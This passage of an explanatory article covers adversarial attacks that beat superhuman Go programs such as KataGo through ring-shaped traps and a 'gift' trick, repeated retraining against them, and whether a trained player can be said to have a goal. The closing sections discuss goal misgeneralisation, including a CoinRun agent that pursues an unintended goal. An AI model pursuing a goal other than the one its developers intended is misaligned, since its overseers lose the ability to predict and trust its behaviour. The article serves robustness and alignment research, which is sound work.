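The adversary developed its winning strategy gradually. Wang and colleagues sampled games from throughout its training, and the Go expert on their team, Kellin Pelrine, looked for patterns. Early on, the adversary beat weak KataGo networks through miscounted liberties, with no strategy a human could follow. After about 220 million training steps, it had a recognisable method. It led KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and left many of its own stones around the group open to capture. KataGo would then use up one of its last two liberties to connect two groups, and lose both. This worked when KataGo played without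 search, but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. Ring-shaped groups became the adversary's usual target at around 270 million steps. It began to set traps that became inescapable several moves before the capture only towards 500 million steps, and then it began to beat KataGo with search as well.

One game against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits shows how the finished attack works. KataGo was Black.

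The adversary's opening was poor. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent, and a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary started to build a small square group in the top left that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edge and let KataGo take the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the attack, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

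From move 74 the adversary began to use the stones in the "dead" group. By then KataGo's stones had formed a ring around them. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary built a wall around the ring, so that it had enemy stones both inside and outside.

Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with simple moves and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for only a few months might have found those moves, but KataGo played elsewhere. Move 189 made the ring impossible to save and decided the game, which went on for another 109 moves.

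In a typical loss, KataGo's network puts the program's chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The next section discusses why the network misjudges rings.

The attack needs space, so on boards smaller than 12 by 12 the adversary never sets up a ring and doesn't win. The attack is also risky, because the adversary gives up most of the board to get its ring. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the researchers' website, lists eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

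### Win rates, and what more search does

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

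The attack works slightly better on the original program than on the patched one it trained against, so it doesn't depend on the patch. The last two rows rest on few games, and after 36 wins in 50 the true win rate could plausibly be from 57 to 84 per cent. Even 57 per cent is remarkable, though, because the opponent searches only 600 positions, while ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

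Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help it, but extra visits did help KataGo. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

The final adversary had partly countered this by setting its traps earlier. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 at 1,600 visits, so a search had to look further ahead to find the danger. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

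Training the adversary took 2,223 processor-days on the same scale, which is 14 per cent of the minimum estimate for KataGo and much more than the pass attack needed. Most of this computation ran KataGo's own searches during the later stages of training. The adversary played less than 2 per cent as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

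### From a win rate to exploitability

A win rate bounds exploitability only if we know who played which colour. If the adversary had played all 1,000 games at 4,096 visits with the colour that wins under perfect play, its 973 wins would not show that its opponent was exploitable.

Wang and colleagues don't report how the colours were split in that match, but the adversary won with both. The sample games on the *Cyclic attack* page include three wins as Black and five as White against the patched program at 4,096 visits. One colour wins under perfect play, and KataGo lost with both, so it lost at least one game that a perfect player would have won.

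A useful bound needs an assumption about the split. Suppose the adversary played 500 games with each colour. The worst case for the bound is that all 27 of its defeats came with the colour that loses under perfect play. It would then have won 473 of 500 games with that colour, or 94.6 per cent, an average score of 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The game value is −1, so

exploitability ≥ 0.892 − (−1) = 1.892

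out of a possible 2. Averaging over both colours, as Murphy does, gives at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

An uneven split of colours wouldn't change the figure much unless nearly all the games used one colour. If the adversary had played only 200 of the 1,000 games with the losing colour, and all 27 defeats were among them, it would still have won 173 of the 200, and the bound would be 1.73. Sampling error could still affect the figure.

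The same calculation is much less informative for ten million visits. If the 50 games were split evenly between colours and all 14 defeats came on the losing colour, that leaves 11 wins in 25 and a lower bound of 0.88. This bound doesn't show whether KataGo is less exploitable with that much search or whether this adversary, whose training stopped at 131,072 visits, is the wrong opponent for it.

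### How badly the adversary plays

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, played both adversaries. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points with each colour, according to *Human games*, another page on the researchers' website.

The adversaries were at a slight disadvantage in these games because their search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, even though the opponent was Wang. A better model of Wang might have helped a little, though the researchers doubt that it would have changed the results. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public during a month on KGS, an online Go server, and reached a novice's rank of about 17 kyu.

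The adversary is much less effective against programs other than KataGo. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman, while its search modelled each of them as KataGo. Those win rates are higher than the best humans could expect, but far below its 97.3 per cent against KataGo.

The adversary also did badly against an early and much weaker KataGo network. Wang and colleagues think this network doesn't recognise the traps either. The network plays a lot of unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group under attack. The stronger networks had learned to avoid such moves.

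### Beating the programs by hand

Pelrine's games suggest that other programs shared KataGo's weakness, despite the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. He studied the adversary's game records, learned the strategy and then played it himself without a computer's help.

He set up a small group for the program to surround, surrounded the ring it formed, and then secured the capture of that ring before the program defended it. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

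In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that filling the gap in the ring was KataGo's best move. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it with 4,096 visits.

On KGS he played JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program available there at the time and had no connection with the researchers. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

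Pelrine's wins are better evidence of a general weakness than the adversary's wins, because he had no access to the programs' networks during play, needed few games, and adapted the strategy to each opponent. Other people have since used the same strategy against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

Pelrine then played JBXKata005 in handicap games, in which the weaker player takes Black and begins with extra stones on the board. He gave the program three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. A human professional given nine stones would win practically every game against anyone. The extra stones made the attack harder because they surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. At move 141 his outer wall still had several gaps, and the program could easily have saved the ring or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

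In Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo, by contrast, Shin received the extra stones. Even a perfect player could have lost that match. Most strong players would expect two extra stones to be enough for Black to win with correct play. If so, White can win only if Black makes a mistake, and Shin may not have made one that mattered in the games he won. The result is a measure of strength, since it indicates roughly how large a head start the best human needs against KataGo.

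A perfect player could not lose a game that it starts nine stones ahead. Nobody has proved that a nine-stone lead guarantees a win with perfect play, but no serious player doubts it, so JBXKata005 must have turned a won position into a lost one against a player well below Shin's level.

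## Why did self-play leave the weakness, and has retraining removed it?

JBXKata005 lost its nine-stone lead by failing to save a ring of its stones. A novice can learn to avoid this mistake from a short explanation, but KataGo and similar programs had not learned to after millions of training games.

### Rings rarely arise between copies of one player

David Wu, who created KataGo, estimates that large rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, not counting rings already safe for another reason. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

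Rare positions have little influence on training. Suppose positions with a ring make up 0.1 per cent of the training data, and the value head always predicts a certain win, +1, for the ring's owner. If the owner always lost, the squared error in those positions would be (−1 − 1)² = 4, which adds 0.004 to the average over all positions. The figure is probably much lower in self-play, because the opponent runs the same network, which also rates the ring as safe, and so seldom attacks it. If the opponent captured the ring in one game in ten, the errors would add only 0.0004. Training could then favour a network that misjudges rings over one that judges them correctly but is slightly less accurate everywhere else.

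The first results of retraining fit this explanation. KataGo's training run began to include a small fraction of games that started from positions with rings, and within two months Wu saw its predictions for many such positions change dramatically. But rarity explains only why nothing corrected the error, not why a network that judges nearly every other group well would overrate rings in the first place.

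### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's theory starts from the design of KataGo's networks, which were convolutional at the time. Each layer of such a network updates every point of the board using only that point and the ones next to it, so information travels one point per layer. To judge a large group, the network has to pass partial results along the group's stones, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

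Counting liberties this way is easy on a group without rings. In a straight chain of four stones with 1, 2, 0 and 1 liberties beside them, each stone adds its own liberties to the count from one side and passes the sum to its neighbour on the other. The third stone receives 3 from its left and 1 from its right, and adding its own 0 gives the correct total of 4. The method also works on branching groups without rings, because only one route along the stones connects any liberty to any given stone.

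On a ring, the partial counts keep circulating. If a ring of 16 stones has three liberties, then after 32 layers each stone has received counts that have gone round twice in both directions, and its total is about 12. A group three moves from capture would look quite safe. To count correctly, the network would have to record which stones each partial count had already passed. This takes more capacity and is harder to learn, so it may not be worthwhile for such rare positions. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear in almost every game and a few layers can take in the whole shape.

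Wu checked the theory by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement went away, which counts against the simpler idea that KataGo has trouble with surrounded groups in general. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that his theory was right in outline.

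Some Go programs occasionally fail to detect that a very large group is about to be captured. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo guards against this with a hand-written routine that supplies liberty counts as input. This fits the theory less well, because a network that receives the counts shouldn't need to work them out. It may still need its own estimate, though, because a race between two groups depends on the liberties each will have several moves later, and the input describes only the current board.

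### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a position. They used pairs of positions that differed only by one or two stones, which completed or broke a ring. The difference didn't change any group's status or the best next move, and it barely affected the score. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

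Layer 26 of the network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In two or three of these channels, breaking the ring changed the numbers across the entire board. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels also stood out when Wang and colleagues compared the original network with one that had since trained on ring positions, running both on the same position. The effect was fainter when the ring was safe from capture, and it disappeared in a control test in which the ring was already broken and they altered a different stone.

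The control test makes it fairly clear that these channels respond to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that they hold a liberty count. If the network miscounts as Wu suggests, the error should begin at the ring's own stones, so a change across the whole board probably comes later, when the network uses its assessment of the ring to predict who will win. The original and retrained networks began to diverge well before layer 26, most clearly from about layer 21, and Wang and colleagues say that the channels may not be the root cause. They also observed the channels without altering them. If changing only the channels' values made KataGo save its ring, that would be much stronger evidence of their role.

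### A network that can see the whole board

If the weakness comes from passing information point by point, a different kind of network might avoid it. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two blocks of points. At every layer, each block can draw on information from any other block.

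The transformer learned entirely from its own games and reached roughly the strength of the best humans at 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, describes three games against professionals. The program won two and lost the other after its opponent, Ryan Li, chose an intricate corner opening called the flying dagger. KataGo had trouble with the same opening until its developers added positions from it to the training. The transformer had trained without those positions. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening.

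The transformer also misjudged rings. The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, where Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer is superhuman. Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest to beat of the programs he attacked in this later work.

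Tseng and colleagues considered whether the transformer's 16 layers were too few to analyse a ring on a full board. If so, it should have done much better on small boards, but the adversary still beat it on boards as small as 13 by 13. They also built an 11-by-11 position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent.

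The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, which was one part of Wu's explanation. The rest of the explanation is unaffected, since a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works on nearly every group and fails on rings. The design of the network may still matter a little. Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network in the same way, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They also cite a study in which a hybrid of the two designs handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though not perfectly.

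Longer training didn't help. The transformer and the convolutional network both became vulnerable early in training, and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. Their experiments can't show which, because every program they tested used both.

### Why deeper search helps without curing the error

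Search can correct a bad estimate only by looking further ahead. If the value head rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, nearly every position the search examines looks safe, and the estimates don't change until the search reaches the capture or comes very close to it.

In the 11-by-11 position this took little extra work, and at 2,048 visits the transformer gave White only a 6.5 per cent chance, which was roughly correct. On a full board, an adversary can set its trap so that the last chance to save the ring comes too many moves before the capture for a shallow search to see. Shallow search therefore explains why the error loses games, but not where the error comes from, because a value head that evaluated rings correctly would avoid the trap without a deep search.

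### KataGo trains on rings

KataGo's developers had fixed earlier weaknesses by hand, and they tried the same with rings. Wu spent several hours choosing positions from the adversary's games and adding variations in which the same group had more or fewer liberties. From mid-December 2022, KataGo started 0.08 per cent of its training games from these positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found other kinds of ring that the program misjudged.

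Retraining worked very well against the original adversary. That adversary had won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but by May 2023 it won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the retrained networks for another 1,155 processor-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in the sample game they show, the ring had moved from the corner to the middle of one side. The adversary had also become worse against the KataGo it first learned to beat, winning 56 per cent of those games.

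Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had been through a year of ring training. They started one of their attacks from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to use rings. It learned a new trick, the gift attack, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

In a gift attack, KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo cannot then take one stone back, because doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the free move to complete a second eye, saving a group that should have died. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which KataGo began offering such gifts at move 206, when they were still harmless. The gifts at moves 344 and 366 each revived a group, and KataGo lost the game as a result.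 KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing.

A second attack on the same network went back to using rings. It won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero in 200 games, and the ring adversary's from 65 per cent to 3. KataGo also learned to resist this ring adversary faster than it had the original one. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds larger, longer rings. It won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Pelrine learned its method too, and beat the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits on his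 third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wanted to fix the weakness without making the program worse at ordinary Go, so they used few ring positions. Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of the 2022 network more heavily against the attack. In each of nine rounds, the copy played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once it stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

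After each round, the victim beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100 per cent, although the adversary played badly. The ninth victim also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59 per cent of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

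The ninth victim lost to a ring that it had never learned to judge. It had not forgotten the earlier attacks, probably because its store of training games was large enough to hold games from every round. Such forgetting can make self-play cycle even in a game of perfect information, and a commenter in the online discussion where Wu set out his theory had predicted it. The network would learn to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another corner, and the network would forget the first lesson while learning the second, so that the two went round the board forever.

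The adversaries varied their rings. One built a very large group inside the ring, and some later ones tended to build a small group. Others claimed an area and waited for the victim to move in and surround part of it. A human can stop all these attacks equally easily, usually by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties, but each seems to have been a partly new problem for the victim.

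Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries without using the first eight victims, since a real attacker would see only the finished program. Both found new ring attacks. One leads the victim to build its ring partly out of bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. An opponent normally can't cut a bamboo joint, because playing on one point of the gap lets the owner connect through the other. The adversary threatens to cut one, and the victim's reply leaves the whole ring open to capture on the next move. The other adversary begins by passing several times.

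### What the attacks cost

Most of these adversaries started from an earlier one, so the training behind an attack can be counted in two ways. The total includes training inherited from earlier adversaries, while the last stage includes only training against the new victim or programs closely related to it. Both columns give the adversary's training as a share of its victim's, and the last-stage figures are calculated from the processor-days that Tseng and colleagues report.

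| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Total cost | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 4.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | 5.1% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | 3.3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
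| Ninth victim | ninth adversary's ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 3.6% |
| Ninth victim | ring with bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Ninth victim | ring after passing | 512 | 91% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 73% |

The figure in the first row is 10 per cent, not the 14 per cent Wang and colleagues reported, because the later estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher. The transformer's row looks so different because the transformer trained for only 563 processor-days, a quarter of the processor time the original adversary used.

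These shares make attacks look as if they take little compute partly because nearly all of KataGo's training went into playing Go well in general, not into defending rings. Over the nine rounds, the extra training for the victims took 282 processor-days and the training for the adversaries took 5,114. So once an attack was known, learning to stop it took about one eighteenth as much compute as finding it.

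### Why the next attack still works

A fixed adversary is easy to stop because it keeps playing in much the same way. Its games contain thousands of similar positions in which the victim's forecast is badly wrong, and a modest change to the network is enough to correct those forecasts. In the first of the nine rounds, most of the improvement came within 14 processor-days.

Retraining only has to make the network give the right answer in positions like those the adversary produces, which it can do without teaching the network a correct rule about rings. Once those answers are right, training stops correcting the network, so it can go on misjudging rings of another size, in another place or with another shape inside. The next adversary then searches for the cases that retraining missed, and it needs only one kind of ring that the network misjudges and that it can reliably produce.

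The error probably survived self-play because rings were rare there, but rarity doesn't explain why it survives retraining. If the network had lacked only examples, playing 18 per cent of its retraining games against ring-building opponents should have been enough. The error persists because the network generalises poorly from one ring to another.

Different defences also share some weaknesses. The ninth adversary won 66 per cent of games against KataGo's official December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network.

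Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. They suggest finding ways to produce varied adversaries faster or to make the victim learn more from each one. They also mention training against a population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, but they did not try it.

### How much harder KataGo has become to beat

Retraining did make KataGo harder to beat. The May 2024 network lost 56 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits to the strongest attack anyone had trained against it, while the 2022 network had lost 82 per cent to the original adversary even with a million visits. Three of the later attacks also win far less often when KataGo searches more. The win rate of the adversary that uses bamboo joints fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096, and that of the one that begins by passing fell from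 91 to 5. The gift attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could repeat the attack only when KataGo made a single visit per move.

These programs can still be beaten even when they search heavily. The ninth adversary never trained against more than 512 visits, but it won 42 per cent of games against 65,536. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped its training to save computation, so with more training it would probably have won more than 56 per cent of games.

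A stalled attack doesn't show that a program is safe either. The adversary with the bamboo joints stopped improving after about 1,400 processor-days, but the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly began to beat KataGo playing with search. In the nine rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against victims using as few as 16 visits. Someone who stopped after the eighth round might have thought the problem nearly solved, but the ninth adversary beat all the victims, including the three that had seemed hard to attack.

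Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a robust program. First, it shouldn't lose in ways that a person of ordinary skill could have prevented by taking over for a few moves. Second, an adversary should need a lot of training to beat it. Third, extra search should let it correct its mistakes efficiently. All the defended programs fail the first standard, since an amateur could have saved their games. To test the third, Tseng and colleagues had each program play the adversaries and a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. The programs needed more search to overcome the strongest adversaries than their own copies, although the copies are far better at Go than the adversaries.

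The heavier training also made the program somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits, the ninth victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from and lost 66 per cent of games against it, though it was still far stronger than any human.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network was soon surpassed as the strongest KataGo network. A series of larger networks began to appear that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their attack software would have needed changes to run them. According to KataGo's training site, more strong networks arrived in March and April 2026. The first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to transformers for self-play in late August. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models.

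The site measures this strength with Elo ratings from about 2.1 million games, all between KataGo networks. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated for that reason, and a variety of networks are used as opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. This variety reduces such effects only among those networks. The site reports no games between the 2026 networks and an adversary trained to beat them, so the ratings don't indicate how exploitable the 2026 networks are.

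The earlier experiments don't settle the question either. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to ring attacks, so switching to a transformer is unlikely to be enough on its own. But that program had never trained on ring positions, whereas KataGo's transformers joined a training run that had used them since 2022. Combining a transformer with that training could make the program harder to attack than either change alone, or a new adversary could find another ring in a few hundred processor-days, as happened in 2024.

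### Starting games from unusual positions

Developers have also tried to broaden what self-play covers without knowing the weaknesses in advance. KataGo starts about 14 per cent of its training games from selected positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. Its developers also trained a network for 9-by-9 boards, KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, for several months on games from many diverse positions. They say it is much stronger overall at that board size than the main networks, but overall strength doesn't show how it would fare against an opponent trained to beat it.

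A more systematic method comes from Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*. Their program keeps a list of positions that it has misjudged and starts many of its training games from them. It scores each position by its regret, which here means

regret = average of (V − z)² from that position to the end of the game

where V is the search's estimate of the result and z is the actual result. If the program expects to win with a value of 0.9 throughout and then loses, the regret is (0.9 + 1)² = 3.61. If it wins, the regret is only 0.01. A second network learns to pick out high-regret positions, including some that the search considered but that never occurred in the game.

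Tsai and colleagues applied this method to a strong 9-by-9 Go program that had almost stopped improving. Its win rate against a KataGo network of the same size rose from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent. The same amount of ordinary self-play raised it to only 70.2 per cent, and restarting from random past positions left it at 69.2 per cent. In a separate analysis of Go, Othello and Hex, they compared each position's regret when it joined the list with its regret when it left. For 9-by-9 Go the average fell from 0.655 to 0.296, so the method corrects many of the mistakes it finds.

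The method could help with rings if one copy of the program sometimes captured the other's ring. That game would have a high regret, and the program would return to the position repeatedly. But if neither copy ever attacks the ring, the program correctly predicts that the ring's owner will win, so the regret stays near zero and the position is never added to the list. Tsai and colleagues describe the method as improving robustness, but in Go they measured its effect on playing strength, on 9-by-9 boards. The ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues tested won only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger.

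## What goal, if any, did the trained player acquire?

KataGo's developers meant it to win at Go, which makes winning its intended goal. Its acquired goal, meaning what the trained program can be said to pursue, could be something else. Training adjusts a network only on the positions that self-play produces, and in those positions different aims can lead to the same moves. At least five descriptions fit a program that beats professionals and then loses a ring that a novice could save:

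| Attribution | What it leads us to expect |
|---|---|
| It aims at unexploitable play | It guards against the most damaging reply, however unlikely |
| It aims to win and misjudges some positions | It saves the ring as soon as it detects the danger |
| It aims to win only against opponents like itself | Its estimates are right for games between copies and wrong for other games |
| It aims at a high value estimate | It heads for positions that its network rates highly, whether or not they are winning |
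| It has no goal, only habits of play | It repeats familiar patterns even where they lose |

### Confidence until the capture

KataGo's network usually puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until about a move before it loses the ring. It made the same error against the pass attack: in the games Wang and colleagues sampled, KataGo's estimate after its last move was always above 99.5 per cent, although it nearly always lost. A network could evaluate these positions correctly, since the adversary's network predicted an adversary win 98.6 per cent of the time, very close to the true rate of 98.8 per cent.

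KataGo's moves fit its estimate that it is winning. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes KataGo playing elsewhere on the board while its ring of stones is under attack, often with the slightly lazy moves that AlphaGo made when it was far ahead.

This is strong evidence against a player that detects the danger and ignores it, but it does little to separate the five attributions. A player that aimed at unexploitable play would also leave the ring undefended if it judged the ring safe. A player that aimed at a high estimate would already have one. If KataGo aims only to beat copies of itself, the 99 per cent estimate might even be accurate, since a copy would seldom attack the ring. A network can also overrate rings out of habit.

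The evidence leans slightly against unexploitable play being the program's goal. A player 100 points ahead who wanted to be safe against every reply would give up a few points to secure the ring.

### What more search changes

KataGo loses less often when it searches more, but this alone doesn't show that its judgement improves, because it might just build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare it to a person who hates mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one even if they are bad at telling mushrooms apart.

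Pelrine's ten test positions avoid this problem because the ring was already on the board. KataGo chose a winning move in none of them at 1,600 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. A dislike of rings can't explain why it chose winning moves in more positions when it searched longer.

The result counts against the view that the whole program has only habits, since a fixed habit doesn't improve when the program looks further ahead. The network alone might still have only habits, because people wrote the search, and it favours moves with a high average value whatever the network has learned.

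The other four attributions remain possible. When the search reaches the capture, the estimate for leaving the ring alone falls, so a program whose goal is a high estimate has the same reason to save the ring as one whose goal is to win. Unexploitable play also requires saving it. A player whose only goal is to beat copies of itself should save it too, because a copy that searches more will also find the capture more often.

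### What training on rings changes

After KataGo's training started a few self-play games from ring positions, its estimates for many of those positions changed a lot. This counts against the idea that KataGo aims only to beat copies of itself and had judged those games correctly. The value head learns from the results of games between copies. If the copies had not attacked the rings and the rings' owners had won, the results would have confirmed the old estimates. So the old estimates must have been wrong even for games between copies.

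Saying that KataGo aims only to beat copies of itself does not help explain its defeats if it misjudges some games against those copies. KataGo also beats people and other programs that play quite differently from it.

Retraining provides less evidence about the other goals attributed to the program. A program that aimed at a high estimate would gain nothing from a correction that lowered its estimate for rings, but it couldn't have prevented the correction, because it doesn't choose its own training.

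New kinds of ring still beat the retrained networks. This suggests that KataGo learned many separate judgements instead of one rule about liberties, which fits the habits view. These losses are also compatible with KataGo having a constant aim to win but gaps in its knowledge of how to do so.

One commenter in the discussion where Wu set out his theory treated the running total he describes as a second concept of liberties, simpler to compute than the true count. It is therefore unclear whether the network misjudges the liberties of a ring or correctly computes a slightly different quantity that usually matches them.

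### Stones for nothing

In the gift attack from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent goal. The gift doesn't help it against a copy of itself or any other opponent, and it doesn't make KataGo harder to exploit.

Habit is the obvious explanation, and the search rule quoted earlier shows how habit can determine the choice of move even in a program built to look for wins. If every candidate has the same average value, only the rule's bonus for likely and neglected moves separates them. The search always visits the move with the largest bonus, which makes the visits roughly proportional to the policy head's probabilities. Three moves with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent get about 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the visits, so the search returns roughly the probabilities it was given.

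This is roughly what happens when a program evaluates every move as winning. A gift that loses two stones but not the game, like the one at move 206 of the sample game, is therefore weak evidence about KataGo's aim. It is mainly evidence against the idea that KataGo plays for every point. The later gifts were real errors because they lost the game. They fit the habits view best, but they also fit a program that aims to win, fails to detect the danger and falls back on habit.

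Of the five attributions, the best overall is that the player aims to win but judges some positions poorly, although habit is also needed to explain the gifts.

### Pursuing the wrong goal, or failing at the right one

A program can fail because it lacks skill or because it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues call the second case goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it after training, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end, usually without collecting the coin.

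KataGo's defeats look much more like failure at the right goal than competent pursuit of a wrong one. If it were pursuing a wrong one competently, it should do well by some other standard while it loses. That standard isn't a large margin, since KataGo lost by about 90 to 170 points at ten million visits. A high value estimate is a better candidate, because KataGo has one for most of the game. But the estimate then collapses, and a player skilled at keeping it high should have avoided the trap.

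The two programs also responded differently to more varied training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level, as though its goal had changed. KataGo's corrections were much narrower, and a ring of a new shape could still beat it. That is more like learning separate facts than acquiring a new goal, although the games are too different for the comparison to be strong evidence.

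### Why the moves don't settle the question

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a player's goal from its behaviour. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that even a perfect player's moves are consistent with many different goals. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, all moves are equally good, so any behaviour counts as perfect.

Mistakes make the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a player into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into moves. The planner includes the player's false beliefs and bad reasoning. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

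p(R) = π

A planner is a function that maps reward functions to policies. For any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that maps one to the other, such as the planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. So even complete knowledge of how KataGo would play in every position wouldn't determine its goal.

Three extreme decompositions fit every policy:

- The player wants nothing, and the planner always produces its usual moves. This is the habits view in mathematical form.
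- The player wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and chooses them for that reason.
- The player wants to avoid exactly those moves, and always chooses what it wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the extreme decompositions of a policy into a reward and a planner, because these are among the simplest. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and gives a decomposition about as simple as the original. KataGo's moves therefore fit both a goal of winning that it usually pursues well and a goal of losing that it usually pursues badly.

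Real games contain milder versions of the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues studied ten games that the cyclic adversary lost. In six of them, KataGo broke through the stones around its ring. It may have been responding to the danger, but it may also have been lucky, because it usually broke through with moves that would also have been a normal way to finish a game it was winning.

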